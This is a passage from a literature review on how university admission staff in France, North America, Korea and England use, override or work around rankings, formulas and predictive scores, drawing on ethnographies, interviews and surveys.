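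By default, the tool leaves a mark out of the calculation if it is missing because the student was ill or the school had no teacher. Tiberj found no limit on the number of marks it can leave out, and every candidate must still have a rank. The list may therefore place a candidate with a full record next to one ranked on only a few marks, and a committee member who looks only at the ranks won't see the difference.

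Frouillou and colleagues found that in the first years of Parcoursup, formerly non-selective degrees tried out different combinations of criteria, and that both criteria and weights could vary widely between courses. This is good evidence that staff used their power over the formula. It doesn't show whether they changed the formula between seasons after reflection, or ran it again the same afternoon because a favourite candidate had ranked too low. The published criteria could look the same in either case.

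*Sélectionner pour mieux régner* (2025), an inquiry in the journal Multitudes, compares three local ranking procedures as part of social selection at the entrance to university. It examines how each ranking comes about and how much room for manoeuvre the professors in charge have. Comparison is useful here because members of a single committee may regard a setting as obvious until they learn that others chose differently with the same software. Three cases can reveal such choices, but they can't show how often French committees make them.

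### Getting round the procedure

Selective reading is the best-documented of the five practices in French research, followed by changes to the formula. There are also some clear workarounds, but most happen outside the ranking software.

Some institutions obtained extra time before they had to join Parcoursup, and others added their own selection stage, such as an admission interview, to the official procedure. Allouch and colleagues found these practices especially in elite schools and in faculties such as health and law, where staff already thought of selection as natural. Teachers there had once been able to favour certain school tracks or set their own written tests, and some felt that the reforms standardized their intake. An extra interview that the rules do not provide for is much closer to a workaround than an authorized delay is.

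Allouch and colleagues describe more such practices in admission to master's degrees, which has its own rules and platform. These cases show what the same kind of staff do when they find the instructions unclear, although they don't involve the Parcoursup ranking tool. Some courses admitted more students than they had places for. Some used appeals from rejected applicants as a reserve list when numbers fell short. Staff had reason to do this, since a course with too few students might not open and its teachers could lose their hours. Participants recognized the legal risk, and some called the practices nests of litigation.

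Only five of the 80 interviews in that study were with academics, so it can't show how widespread any of this is. It does suggest that staff may work around a procedure to fill a course, keep the peace on campus or preserve their previous way of choosing students, and not only because they disagree with its assessment of a candidate.

In 2019 some degree programmes were still boycotting the ranking while others approved every application, according to AEF info's *Parcoursup Comment des commissions d'examen des vœux qui avaient refusé de siéger* (2019). Other teachers have refused to process files for practical reasons. Since April 2024, teachers have needed a one-time code to log in to Parcoursup, and SNESUP complained that they had to generate it with an app on their own smartphones. Some had no smartphone, and others wanted to keep theirs for private use. Their refusal led to conflicts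 with local administrators. An analyst who saw only that a teacher had opened no files could easily mistake this for a protest against ranking or for neglect.

### Who gained power

Some academics did not want the power to rank applicants, unlike the police officers and legal professionals in Brayne and Christin's study, who worried about losing influence to software. Lauricella cites 2018 work by Olivier Beaud and François Vatin in which academics, particularly on non-selective degrees, saw the task as the "dirty work" of social sorting. The task was even less appealing because it mainly involved setting up a local algorithm and only secondarily examining applications with care.

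The committees also had to share this new power. Frouillou, Pin and van Zanten argued in 2019, in a passage quoted in Frouillou's 2025 talk, that giving responsibility to individual courses came with more discretion for the state's regional education offices. At the same time, central control grew, because the platform covered more courses and managed the rules on applicants' home areas nationally. The rector sets quotas that can reorder a list that a committee may have spent days ranking, down to who should be 150th and who 151st.

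Allouch and colleagues heard a related complaint about the rector's commission. Rectors can ask a university to take students who have not been admitted anywhere, even on a course that does not match their plans, and the university can refuse. Teachers, who had themselves ranked applicants in private, often wondered how the commission had reached its decision.

In most countries with centralized admission, including Germany, Spain, Finland, Sweden and Tunisia, the platform produces the rankings automatically from criteria set by each course or shared across a field, according to Lauricella. The criteria are usually public. Teachers in these systems can still exercise discretion when they write the rules, but they have less opportunity to adjust the result once they have seen who is on the list. The French system keeps that opportunity open, which could help an applicant with an unusual history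 if someone has time to notice the file, but could equally help a candidate with a friend on the committee.

Much of the committee's discretion lies in setting the coefficients and the limits of the middle group, and in choosing the order in which members read a file. "Displaced discretion" is a fair description of this, but not all the judgement has moved into the formula. Where members read the files in the middle group, they still judge applicants individually, although the formula determines which applicants are in that group.

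### Researchers who study their own profession

Many researchers who have studied French committees are academics, as are the people who staff them. Tiberj wrote about a formula built for Tiberj's own institution. Frouillou teaches sociology and has studied applications to sociology degrees. In 2020 Frouillou and Julie Le Mazier co-wrote a chapter whose title refers to women who are teachers, sociologists and union members "engaged against Parcoursup", which appears to describe the two of them.

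This closeness has advantages, since a colleague is more likely than a stranger to gain the trust of people who deliberate in secret, and knows what the work normally involves. An outsider might take a teacher sorting a spreadsheet for routine preparation, but someone who has ranked applicants would know to ask why the teacher sorted by mathematics first and whether anybody planned to look below row 800.

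But researchers who have to go on working with the people they describe may leave out an embarrassing episode, particularly if everyone in the department would recognize it. Researchers who oppose selection may be quicker to notice a file that nobody read than one that a careful reader saved from rejection. Someone who has sorted applications by marks for years may no longer find the practice worth writing down.

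Sociology committees are also convenient for sociologists to study, but a sociology degree with empty places is very different from an oversubscribed law or psychology degree. The findings aren't necessarily too harsh on committees in general, because sociologists know a lot about unequal schooling and one might expect their committees to be unusually alert to it. If marks still dominate how these committees treat unusual files, committees with more applicants and less interest in unequal schooling probably do no better, though only a study of them could confirm this.

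Platform data help with some of these problems, because a researcher can examine rankings without depending on colleagues' goodwill. But the data can't replace observation of disagreements, in which teachers have to give reasons that neither a coefficient nor a final rank would record. Frouillou and three other researchers are now studying master's admission in sports science, including how committee members analyse applications, what they consider a fair ranking, and what conflicts arise between them and how these relate to their own careers.

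## Fieldwork in North American colleges

Centennial College, a public college in Ontario, Canada, uses machine learning to forecast how many people will enrol and which students will graduate. *This is not a data problem* (McConvey and Guha, 2024) describes how the college's staff deal with these predictions. Between May and August 2023, McConvey, a full-time employee of the college, interviewed 33 people, including students, professors, deans, data analysts and two vice-presidents. Most interviews were by video and lasted 30 to 60 minutes. McConvey also read documents the interviewees shared and observed one meeting about data.

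The two researchers call this an ethnographic case study, but it relies much more on what people said about their work than on observation. Their list of interviewees has no category for admission officers. The study is therefore better evidence of how a college uses predictions in general than of how it chooses applicants.

Ontario's colleges had strong financial reasons to want forecasts. Over a decade, the public share of their funding fell from 54% to 32%, and the province froze tuition fees for domestic students. Colleges turned to recruiting abroad, and their international student numbers grew sixfold between 2009 and 2019.

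### Forecasts and alerts at Centennial

Centennial has two kinds of enrolment model. One estimates how likely each person is to enrol, and the other predicts the number of students in each programme. Managers use the forecasts to plan timetables, staffing, budgets and rooms. McConvey and Guha don't report anyone using them to accept or reject an applicant.

In 2022–23 the college introduced a separate set of models, the Early Alert System, which estimates each student's chance of graduating. Advisers see a student's category (red, yellow or green) but not the probability behind it. In the latest version, the college counts the quarter of students with the lowest estimated chances as at risk, so it will flag about a quarter of students even in a year when nearly everyone does well.

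Centennial's algorithms come closest to admission in one version of the Early Alert System, which scores people who have applied but not yet registered. Advisers use the scores to decide whom to offer support such as counselling, and nobody in the study described using them in admission decisions. But a college that already estimates whether each applicant would graduate could easily start using those estimates for selection. McConvey and Guha recall that Simon Newman, then president of Mount St. Mary's University in the United States, proposed using predictive analytics to weed out students who were unlikely to graduate.

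Centennial's advisers already had informal rules for spotting students who might struggle. They were surprised that the model for new applicants relied mainly on a combination of age, programme and the season in which the person applied. Nobody could explain why this combination mattered. But the data team had based the result on ten years of records, and a director accepted it, saying "it's hard to argue with that".

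Advisers couldn't tell from a red label whether a student's grades were falling or the student had simply started in winter, so the advising team built a dashboard to look into the reasons. An academic school that couldn't get the data it needed from the central office also built its own dashboard. This is the study's clearest workaround, although it had nothing to do with admission.

The dean who described the school's dashboard also received conflicting enrolment projections from the data office and the international team, and had to work out which to use and when. With two forecasts, managers can choose the one that better supports their case for staff or money.

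A single data scientist built the models with DataRobot, a commercial product that fills in missing data, trains several models and recommends one. The current team didn't know why its predecessors had chosen DataRobot. The data scientist could do little to change a model except give it different data, and they alone decided whether the result was accurate enough to use. The accuracy was confidential, and the data scientist would say only that it was "more than half" and that a model below 60% would be unusable.

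Such an accuracy figure means little without the graduation rate. If 70% of students graduate, predicting that everyone will graduate is right 70% of the time. Advisers could not make even this comparison. A director on the advising side trusted the data team to look for bias, while the data team had only DataRobot's automated check.

### Power and data

The title of McConvey and Guha's paper comes from a member of the advising team, who was complaining that the college's divisions kept data from one another. McConvey and Guha make a broader argument about power, describing a cycle in which financial pressure leads managers to adopt algorithms, which need more data about students. The business division, which controls the data office, gains influence over academic and advising staff, who increasingly need data to justify what they want. The college then uses its savings and its greater control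 to look for more savings and revenue. One executive, for example, hoped to sell the model that forecast international enrolment.

There is good evidence that influence moved away from teaching staff. The data scientist built the Early Alert System without them, although it predicts success in courses they teach and mark. The professors interviewed did not know which automated systems the college used. McConvey and Guha have less evidence of harm to students. They did not test the models for bias, and the college planned to add records of students' activity on its online learning platform but had not yet done so.

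The college's response to predictions is the best support for their argument. If people who start certain programmes in winter graduate less often, the college could reconsider its winter intake, since it decides which programmes to offer and when. Instead, the alert prompts an adviser to contact the individual student. A more accurate model would not change this choice. Deciding who counts as at risk is also an example of displaced discretion.

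### A college with empty seats

Financial pressure can affect admission without any predictive model. In *Selling Hope and College*, Posecznick (2017) describes a year of fieldwork in 2008–09 at a small private college in the northeastern United States, given the pseudonym Ravenwood. The college had about 1,500 students, mostly Black and Hispanic women who were working adults. A few years earlier, after a sharp fall in enrolment, it had laid off about a hundred staff and five faculty members and closed four satellite campuses. It had no long waiting list from which to fill empty places.

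Recruitment at Ravenwood extended well beyond the admission office. At the 2009 graduation ceremony, a student speaker repeatedly urged the audience to give money and to send relatives and friends to the college. The dean of admissions liked the sentiment but worried that it sounded like a sales pitch. Posecznick's observations suggest that researchers who study only the meetings where staff discuss applications would miss much of the work of filling places at a college like this.

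At Ravenwood, a forecast of which applicants would enroll would probably matter more than a score ranking them, because rejecting a borderline applicant might leave a seat empty. A prediction of who would graduate could be particularly awkward for staff, because a student with poor prospects still pays fees. Posecznick describes a college trying to empower disadvantaged students without exploiting them, and an accurate prediction would make that conflict harder to ignore.

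### How a selective committee treats its own ratings

Selective colleges have the opposite problem, too many applicants, and several researchers have watched their staff at work. *Inside the Black Box*, Jones's 2018 doctoral dissertation, describes the admission committee of an anonymous private liberal arts college. Jones, a former admission officer, observed seven days of committee meetings and interviewed nine of the 13 members. Other colleges had been afraid to let an observer in. Julie Posselt, who studied graduate admission for *Inside Graduate Admissions* (2016), advised Jones on the research design.

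At this college, two officers read each application and rated the applicant's academic record, extracurricular activities and personal qualities, and gave an overall rating. The scale ran from one-minus to seven-plus. The pair could reject an applicant or refer the file to the committee, but could not admit anyone. Of more than 8,000 applications in the regular round, pairs rejected about 60% and referred about 3,200 to the committee.

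The college had no minimum grade or test score, but it rejected applicants with an overall rating of one or two. This cut-off was unusual because readers gave the rating themselves after seeing the whole file, so they could keep an applicant in contention by giving a three.

The committee often set ratings aside. In one case it voted unanimously to admit an athlete at the top of a coach's list who had an academic rating of three-minus and an SAT score below 1200. Members noted that the applicant was a triplet and speculated that this might explain some weak preparation. But much of the decision about such recruits came earlier. Each summer an associate dean checked the academic records of potential recruits and told coaches whom they could encourage to apply. Unless something went wrong, those applicants were almost certain to get in. Jones maintains that the committee still held the power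 to decide, since it voted on every athlete, but for many of them the vote probably made little difference.

High ratings did not guarantee a place either. One applicant had perfect grades, an SAT score of 1570, an academic rating of seven-minus and an overall rating of six-minus. The dean and the admissions director voted to admit her. Two less senior colleagues, one in his first year in the job, voted for the waiting list because they saw no "spark" in her file. Ties went to the less favourable outcome, so she went on the waiting list. The dean had missed the previous six cases that morning because of a computer problem, and one more voter could have changed the result.

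Committee attendance varied. In the early round, a committee meant to have seven members sometimes had four. In the regular round, groups of three to five made the decisions Jones observed, and one group of three voted on 120 applications in a day. Members had to record votes and calculate recent grades while listening to colleagues, and one complained that she couldn't do both.

Jones uses these observations to test the "garbage can" model of organizations, which Cohen and colleagues proposed in 1972. In this model, people with unclear goals and uncertain methods drift in and out of decisions. The outcome depends on which problems, possible solutions and people happen to come together, rather than on a search for the best answer to a given problem. An applicant who plays the oboe is a solution if the orchestra needs an oboist, but much less of one if the committee admitted an oboist last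 month.

The model explains the tied vote well. It explains the athlete's admission less well, because that followed from a clear priority and a procedure that began months earlier. Jones also found the theory compelling before starting the fieldwork, although the dissertation tests it against rival explanations. A committee that passes over an applicant with a high academic rating may be acting consistently, since holistic review has other aims.

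An override can also affect the next decision. After the committee admitted an athlete with an academic rating of five, it considered a stronger student from the same school who lacked a similar athletic claim. One member argued that, given the earlier decision, they should at least defer her. The committee voted four to two to defer her rather than admit her. Members wanted their decisions about a school's applicants to make sense to its counsellor, who knew all the applicants. A score calculated separately for each applicant would not take that into account.

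### One free choice per officer

Jones's college also had a formal way to set aside both the ratings and the committee's vote. At the start of the season, the dean gave each of the 13 officers a playing card that let the officer admit one applicant without giving a reason. The applicant had to meet the college's basic standards and could not be a relative. Unused cards expired at the end of the season. Twelve officers used their cards, and the other returned hers because the committee had already admitted the applicant she had in mind.

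One card went to an applicant with a low academic rating of four-plus. The officer presenting his case called him the "poster child" for the college, citing his interest in the environment and his honest essay. The committee put him on the waiting list, but an officer later used the card to admit him. The card was an override rather than a workaround, because the dean had authorized it and everyone knew the rules. It gave even the newest officer a power that the dean lacked in the tied vote, though only for one applicant a year.

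Stevens had found a similar custom, the "Rule of One Pick", while working for a year and a half in the admission office of a New England college. *Creating a Class* (2007), Stevens's book about the office, also describes how an officer could alter a rating before the committee saw it. As Jones recounts, Stevens had to guess at a rating for class rank when an applicant's school did not provide one. For one applicant, Stevens deliberately inflated the personal rating, influenced by memories of "the nice counselor and the nice campus under the trees".

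An inflated rating is harder to detect than a card or a vote. Colleagues at the meeting see an ordinary-looking number and may agree with it without realizing that someone has inflated it. Anyone who rated files could do this, as Stevens did while visiting as a sociologist. It comes closer to a workaround than anything the committee did openly, although Stevens seems to have acted out of goodwill towards one school, not to get round the procedure.

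### What reviewers keep outside the software

Reviewers also use information that they never enter in the official record. In *Making a Pecan Pie*, Talkad Sukumar, Metoyer and He (2018) studied this at a highly selective private university to suggest better software. They interviewed four reviewers, asked each to think aloud while reading a sample application, and watched about two hours of a mock committee meeting. The university received about 20,000 applications a year, and each reviewer read 1,000 to 2,000 of them in roughly four months, often working extra hours.

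The software stored the applications and gave reviewers a "decision sheet" for codes, ratings and short comments. It calculated little, and reviewers worked out by hand how an applicant compared with classmates, whether grades were rising, and how earlier applicants from the same school had fared. They also relied on what they had learned during visits to schools in their territory. Reviewers better remembered applicants who had met them or emailed them often, which may help applicants confident enough to write.

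Reviewers left much of the reasoning behind their recommendations off the decision sheet. By the committee meeting, a reviewer might have forgotten it and have to reconstruct the case from a few codes. Yet the reviewer who presented an application usually had the most influence over the outcome, because the others had only browsed the file. In most cases the committee kept the existing recommendation.

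Talkad Sukumar and colleagues explain this mainly by the software's design, which displayed information as static text and made comparisons difficult. They do not describe reviewers trying to get round a rule. Their evidence comes from a sample file and a mock meeting, so it can't show which steps tired reviewers skip in the busiest week. But it helps explain why an audit of the official record could miss good reasons for a decision as easily as bad ones.

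The researchers suggested charts and better note-taking tools, and later projects continued in this direction. Metoyer, Chuanromanee and colleagues, in *Supporting Storytelling With Evidence in Holistic Review Processes*, used participatory design for tools to help reviewers who must present a case to a committee. Da, Bu and colleagues, in *rutaBAGA*, developed a system to make reviewers more aware of possible bias as they work. They tried it with 75 people in a simulated review of undergraduate applications and with a PhD admission committee.

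### From hand-made ratings to computed scores

Officers at the two colleges that Jones and Stevens observed rated applicants themselves, and the reviewers in *Making a Pecan Pie* did much the same. *The Brightest Ever* (Kinkead, 1960), an older *New Yorker* report on admission at Yale, describes a committee that had a computed prediction in front of it. Jones draws on this report in detail.

Yale's staff had to convert grades from at least 40 grading systems to a common scale. An E meant "excellent" in some of these systems and "failing" in others. The staff put the adjusted grades and entrance exam results into a regression, a statistical formula that predicted each applicant's first-year grades at Yale. The prediction appeared beside the applicant's name on the committee's list. Of 4,006 predictions, 2,253 (56%) were for boys from schools Yale knew little or nothing about.

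Even with the prediction, committee members spent an hour and a half debating whether a boy from a small fundamentalist sect could adjust to Yale before voting to admit him. The chairman also wondered how to choose between a boy who would get good grades but do little afterwards and a weaker student who might flourish years later. A forecast of first-year grades could not settle either question. Officers may therefore set aside a score they believe to be accurate when it predicts something other than what they want to know.

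An associate dean at Yale told Kinkead that nobody could honestly question the ratings of the top 500 and bottom 500 applicants. He said staff could throw the other applicants' work cards down the stairs, pick any thousand and end up with an equally good class. Some French committees similarly sort applicants into three groups by marks.

Some of what researchers saw with hand-made ratings should also apply to computed scores. A coach who needs a player will still want that player even if a model gives a low score. Committees will still be short of time, and the officer who knows the file best will still have an advantage in the discussion. A college could also keep its cards, whether staff or a model produced the numbers.

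Other practices depend on whether a person or a model produces the rating. Colleagues can ask a reader why an applicant got a five, and the reader can change it to a six. Officers usually can't get an explanation for a model's score or change it, so those who disagree must override it openly, ignore it, or perhaps influence it by changing the information they enter about an applicant. Computed scores could therefore make disagreement more visible in some offices and lead officers in others to express it through the data they enter.

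It is harder to say whether officers would defer more to a computed score. Centennial's advisers accepted a model they couldn't explain, while Jones's officers readily set aside ratings that they and their colleagues had given. But the advisers were deciding whom to help, and contacting a student who turns out to be fine does little harm. Admission officers have a limited number of places and want them for different applicants, so they have more reason to argue.

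Old ratings can also influence new scores. A model trained on past admission decisions, like the one Lee and colleagues studied, learns from whatever led to those decisions, including guessed class ranks, athletic recruitment and officers' discretion. If an officer once gave a school's applicants the benefit of the doubt after a pleasant visit, the model may still give applicants from that school higher scores long after the officer has left.

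## What admission officers say in interviews and surveys

An observer of a committee can see an officer pass over a high rating, but usually has to ask why. In interviews, officers can explain their reasons, and researchers can cover more universities than one observer could visit. In most existing studies, however, researchers asked about admission work done without an algorithm.

The most detailed of these studies is Byun and Bastedo's on South Korea, which applies Lipsky's theory of street-level bureaucrats to admission. It does not involve algorithms. Byun interviewed 25 professional admission officers and 26 professors who evaluate applicants, for one to two hours each, at 14 of the country's most selective universities. Byun also observed training sessions for professors at two of the universities, and the researchers collected government and university documents.

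Korean universities do not publish the names of their evaluators, so Byun found interviewees through alumni networks and referrals. The sample is therefore not representative, but the personal connections seem to have made people more candid. Several described practices their universities had told them to avoid.

### Two ideas of fairness in Korea

The Korean government introduced holistic review in 2007 as an alternative to selection by a single national exam. Evaluators see each applicant's class rank in school subjects, in nine bands from 1 (highest) to 9. They disagree about how to compare ranks from ordinary schools with ranks from "exam schools", which choose pupils by grades and entrance exams and often charge high fees.

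Admission officers wanted to reward applicants who had made the most of what their school offered. One officer said a biology applicant who skipped the hardest biology course was completely different from one whose school did not teach it. Most professors thought exam-school pupils deserved extra credit because those pupils had earned their ranks against very strong classmates. Both groups believed they were correcting an unfair comparison, but their corrections favoured different applicants.

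Many professors acted on this view by adjusting the ranks themselves. One treated a 3 from an exam school as roughly equal to a 1 from another school, and called such adjustments standard practice in the department. Some used the adjusted ranks to decide which files deserved a closer look. Officers had explicitly asked them not to do this. The workaround would leave no trace in a computer log, because the file still showed a 3.

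About a third of the professors disagreed with their colleagues and preferred to judge achievement in context. Some had studied educational inequality or served on diversity committees, and others had attended poorly resourced schools. One of them, as dean of admissions, had widened the gaps in points between rank bands, which helped top students from ordinary schools. The university phased out these efforts after the dean stepped down.

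The two groups also disagreed about an applicant's "fit". Under university guidelines, evaluators were supposed to look for ability and interest in a broad field, such as social science. Professors often wanted commitment to their own subject, partly because they feared that students would enter through an unpopular department and then switch. That preference favoured applicants whose schools offered specialized courses and clubs.

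### Who could ignore the rules

Korean admission officers were responsible for training professors and keeping them to the guidelines, but had little power to do so. Many were on short contracts, and their salaries came from government funding, which the government could withdraw if a university departed from its published criteria. One officer described the heartbreak of reading an impressive essay but having to give a lower mark because the school transcript did not support a higher one.

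Professors had much less to lose. At worst, the university would not ask them to evaluate applicants again, and many considered the work a nuisance anyway. One engineering professor, who gave women higher marks for personal character to correct the department's gender imbalance, told officers to "fire me if you will".

The universities' main safeguard was to have at least two people evaluate each applicant, with a further check if their scores differed too much. Professors knew about this check, and one said that flagged evaluators had to write an explanation, so it was worth knowing how large a difference would trigger a flag. Suppose a university averages two scores out of 100 and flags differences of more than 10 points. A professor who expects a colleague to give 80 can give 89 without being flagged, which raises the average from 80 to 84.5 and could easily decide a borderline case. The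 check also fails if both evaluators share the same preference, and one senior professor held private briefings to teach junior colleagues how to adjust exam-school ranks.

When asked directly, most officers denied that professors' preferences affected who got in, and pointed to training and double marking. A chief admission officer called the question "very dangerous" because it challenged the legitimacy of the whole system. The officers' jobs depended on that legitimacy, so their denials are weak evidence about outcomes, but they show what the officers felt they had to defend.

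Byun and Bastedo conclude that this discretion undermines the government's attempts to widen access. They cite figures from government audits of 13 universities that are consistent with this conclusion. Under holistic review, the universities admitted 16.7% of exam-school applicants and 9.1% of others. Under exam-based admission, the rates were 29.9% and 16.3%. Exam-school applicants were about 1.8 times as likely to get in under either system. But the figures do not account for how strong the applicants were, and we cannot tell from the interviews how many decisions the professors' adjustments changed.

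### Local knowledge and the market in England

Jones, Hall and Bragg (2018), in *If they've had a middle class upbringing that's not their fault*, found similar disagreements within a single prestigious English university, which received more than 20,000 undergraduate applications a year. (This Jones is not the researcher who observed the American college committee.) They interviewed 13 academic and administrative staff in three disciplines, only one of whom reported any formal training for the role.

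Ruth, an administrator in an arts discipline, relied on her knowledge of the colleges near the university and the difficulties their students faced. Her colleague Tamsin worried about offending the independent schools that sent the university many applicants. Kelly, an administrator in a social science discipline, had long made admission decisions alone. Lucas, a newly arrived academic, thought administrators had too much control and spoke of meeting recruitment targets and winning students over.

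People with similar backgrounds reached opposite conclusions. Graham, the academic in charge of arts admission, and Tamsin were both the first in their families to attend university. Graham wanted to help applicants in the same position, but Tamsin thought it unfair to penalize applicants for having had advantages.

Graham had the authority to act on his view. The discipline had used a points system that might give one point for an evening job in a supermarket and two or three for volunteering at a theatre. He decided that the system favoured applicants from independent schools, so he overhauled it.

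The university also flagged applicants from disadvantaged backgrounds and let departments lower those applicants' offers by one grade. Sheila, a senior administrator in a highly competitive physical science discipline, printed the flag and put it with the application for the interviewer, but said of the lower offer, "we've never had to use it". She found it annoying when flagged applicants wrote in to ask for one. The department was allowed to decline, so this was discretion rather than a workaround. Still, an auditor who checked only whether the flag had reached the file would not have learned that the department never used the lower offer.

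Thirteen interviews at one university can't establish how common any of this is. Jones and colleagues also relied on what people said they did, and some accounts were inconsistent. Kelly, for example, argued for considering what applicants had been through, but also recalled telling one applicant that she didn't look at which school people came from.

Commercial pressure can also shape an applicant pool before anyone reads a file. Desir (2022), in *Keyholding or Gatekeeping*, a University of Southern California thesis, examined how highly selective American colleges choose which high schools to visit by analysing the language of admission officers' job descriptions and interviewing officers about their roles and travel schedules. Offices constantly had to balance the market's demands against their commitments to equity. According to the thesis, staff in a typical office use figures such as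 family income, average test scores and past applications to predict how many applicants a visit might produce. The study can't show how officers judge files because it is about recruitment, but a school that never gets a visit may produce few applicants.

### What American officers mean by "holistic"

In *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Holistic Review?*, Bastedo, Bowman and colleagues (2018) tested whether officers' ideas about admission matched their decisions. They surveyed 311 officers at 174 selective American colleges and held focus groups with 15 of them. All had attended a professional conference in 2014, and 31% of those invited took part.

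Nearly 95% said they used holistic review, but they meant different things by it. The researchers sorted their written definitions into three main types:

| Definition | Main idea | Share of officers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | Consider every part of the application | 50% |
| Whole person | Consider the applicant's character and possible contribution as well | 19% |
| Whole context | Also judge achievements against the opportunities available | 29% |

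The whole-context definition is close to the one Bastedo later set out in *Holistic Admissions*. It was most common at the most selective colleges, where 47% of officers gave it, compared with about a quarter elsewhere. Eight officers at one large public university also differed, with four describing whole-file review and four describing whole-context review.

Each officer also judged three invented applicants. One had excellent results from an upper-middle-class school, and another had weaker results from a similar school. The third had taken the hardest courses available at a poorer school but had lower test scores than the first. Officers could recommend rejection, the waiting list or admission. The researchers gave about half of the officers, chosen at random, detailed information about the schools and how each applicant compared with classmates.

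An officer's definition alone had no significant effect on recommendations for the applicant from the poorer school. At the most selective colleges, detailed information helped that applicant more if the officer held the whole-context view. But the same combination also helped the weaker applicant from the wealthy school, which concern for disadvantage does not easily explain. The researchers suggested that the details may have drawn attention to the school's strength. They found no combined effect at the less selective colleges.

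When Bastedo and colleagues compared the three applicants directly, officers with the whole-context view treated the poorer applicant relatively better, largely because they were less favourable to the strongest applicant. The paper's headline finding, that these officers were disproportionately likely to admit the poorer applicant, therefore simplifies the results.

The link may be stronger than the study could detect. An officer who wrote "we read everything" in a survey box may consider context every day without mentioning it. The researchers would have put that officer in the wrong group, making definitions seem to matter less. But they did not assign the definitions at random, so officers with the whole-context view may have differed in other ways.

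### Asking about AI

Few studies have asked admission staff about AI directly. Researchers who interviewed 34 admission and advising staff at their own institution summarised their findings in eCampus News (2025). Both groups liked the idea of automating routine work such as calculating grade averages, and nobody feared losing their job. Admission staff were more resistant than advising staff and trusted colleagues' judgement more than an algorithm's. Many staff felt that relying on AI would mean shirking their responsibilities, and some were uncomfortable using AI themselves while discouraging applicants from doing so.

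An officer might ignore a displayed score, even an accurate one, partly because these staff take pride in reading files and arguing for applicants. A score threatens that part of the job in a way that a grade calculator does not. But the summary doesn't describe how anyone used a score on a real application.

In February 2025, ETS, a testing organization, and NAGAP, an association for graduate enrolment staff, surveyed NAGAP's members about which uses of AI were ethical. *The Algorithm at the Gate* (Gooch and Haviland, 2026) reports the average answers on a scale from 1 (clearly unethical) to 4 (clearly ethical). Using AI for a first-pass evaluation followed by human review averaged 2.89, and using it to produce a holistic score from several application materials averaged 2.70. Letting AI judge an application without further human evaluation averaged 1.54.

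Survey respondents saw a large ethical difference between AI that advises a person and AI that replaces one. Yet only 23% felt they understood bias in AI well enough to use that knowledge in decisions, so most would be poorly prepared to oversee an AI's score. About 73% expected AI to make evaluating candidates easier within two to four years, but 71% did not expect it to make admission fairer. The respondents chose to take part, and only 206 of the association's 1,207 members answered any of the survey.

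No interview study from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover how officers used a model's score on real applications. Recent work mostly addresses other questions. *Assessing the person or the project* (2025), for example, draws on interviews with 65 academics at Oxford and Cambridge about how disciplines choose doctoral students. One likely reason for the gap is that few officers have used such scores. *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a College Board survey with 345 respondents, in which fewer than 5% of colleges used AI to review written application materials. Most respondents were senior managers, who might not know if a reader privately used a chatbot.

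### When people describe their own work

Interviews are good evidence of what staff consider legitimate. The Korean professor who adjusted class ranks thought this was fair, while the officers thought it breached the guidelines. A record of the final marks would not have shown either view. Interviews can also reveal practices that an observer would miss because they are entirely mental.

Interviews and surveys are much weaker evidence of how often people do something. Staff may hide a workaround that could get them fired, and those most at risk have the strongest reason to keep quiet. In Korea, this probably made professors look freer with the rules than officers, although the two groups did differ in power. Honest staff can also misjudge their own habits. An officer who always opens the transcript first may sincerely claim to give every part of the file equal attention.

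One remedy is to compare what people say with what they do. Zimdars (2010), in *Fairness and undergraduate admission*, combined interviews at Oxford with observations of eight admission meetings and statistics on who got in. Private-school applicants had a lower chance of admission. Tutors' adjustments for applicants' schooling could account for this, so the tutors' explanations could be compared with a pattern in the results.

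### Would officers who disagree treat a score differently?

These studies offer some evidence that officers who disagree about fairness may also respond differently to the same displayed score. In Korea, professors and officers read the same class rank in different ways. In the American simulation, detailed school information had different effects at the most selective colleges depending on how the officer defined holistic review.

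But officers can disagree about applicants and still respond to a score in the same way. For example, one officer might admit 10% of a set of applicants and another 5%. If raising every displayed score by two points changes neither figure, the officers have different standards but both ignore the score. In the American simulation, differences between officers accounted for about 32% of the variation in recommendations. This figure reflects how much more generous some officers were than others, including differences between their colleges, but it doesn't measure how they would respond to a score.

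Officers can also ignore a score for different reasons. One may think it doesn't account for disadvantage, while another may think it can't measure character. Two officers with the same idea of fairness may treat the score differently because only one of them trusts statistical models.

How professors treat class ranks is also an imperfect guide to how they would treat a model's score. A Korean professor adjusted class ranks because they did not account for the strength of the school. If a model already accounted for school strength, the professor would have less reason to adjust its score, or might unknowingly correct for it again. Incentives also matter. One professor followed the officers' guidance when evaluating applicants to other departments, but not when choosing students for the professor's own. Whether someone follows a model's score might therefore depend on which department the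 applicants would join, even if the person's beliefs stay the same.

The inference is plausible but does not follow from the disagreement alone. Even an average effect close to zero, like the 0.42 percentage points that Lee and colleagues measured, could arise if some officers followed the score and others reacted against it. To find out, researchers would need to record officers' views of fairness, then randomly vary the scores each officer sees across many files.

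## Accounts by people who built or reset the tools

Someone who writes a ranking formula can apply it and another formula to the same applicants and count who gets through under each. Vincent Tiberj did this at Sciences Po Bordeaux, a selective school of political studies, when it joined Parcoursup in 2020.

The school used to choose students by written exam. In 2017, scholarship holders made up only 4% of those admitted, and another 4% had a parent in clerical or manual work. The director asked Tiberj in June 2018 to reform the procedure. Under the new plan, a formula would pick a first group of applicants, and staff would then interview them and read their files. The school dropped the interviews because of Covid and relied on the formula and the files. It had 275 places, and applications rose from 2,643 in 2019 to 4,949 in 2020.

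### Two ways to count a mark

The standard decision-aid tool adds up raw marks, but Tiberj's formula uses the applicant's distance from the class average in each subject, converted to a scale from 0 to 20. It includes results from the early *baccalauréat* exams unchanged.

An invented example shows how the Bordeaux method can reverse the order of two applicants. Anna has 17 out of 20 in history, in a class that averages 14.5. Paul has 16, in a class that averages 11.5. In the French exam, Anna gets 16 and Paul 14. If history and French count equally, the standard tool puts Anna ahead by 33 points to 30. The Bordeaux method uses the gap between each applicant's history mark and the class average, which is 2.5 points for Anna and 4.5 for Paul. If gaps from −5 to +5 are converted to the full 0 to 20 scale, their history scores become 15 and 19, which puts Paul ahead by 33 points to 31.

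The range of the conversion determines how much standing out in class counts relative to a good exam result. If it ran from −10 to +10 instead, the two history scores would be 12.5 and 14.5, and Anna and Paul would tie at 28.5. A committee could easily treat the choice of range as a technical detail and leave it to its programmer.

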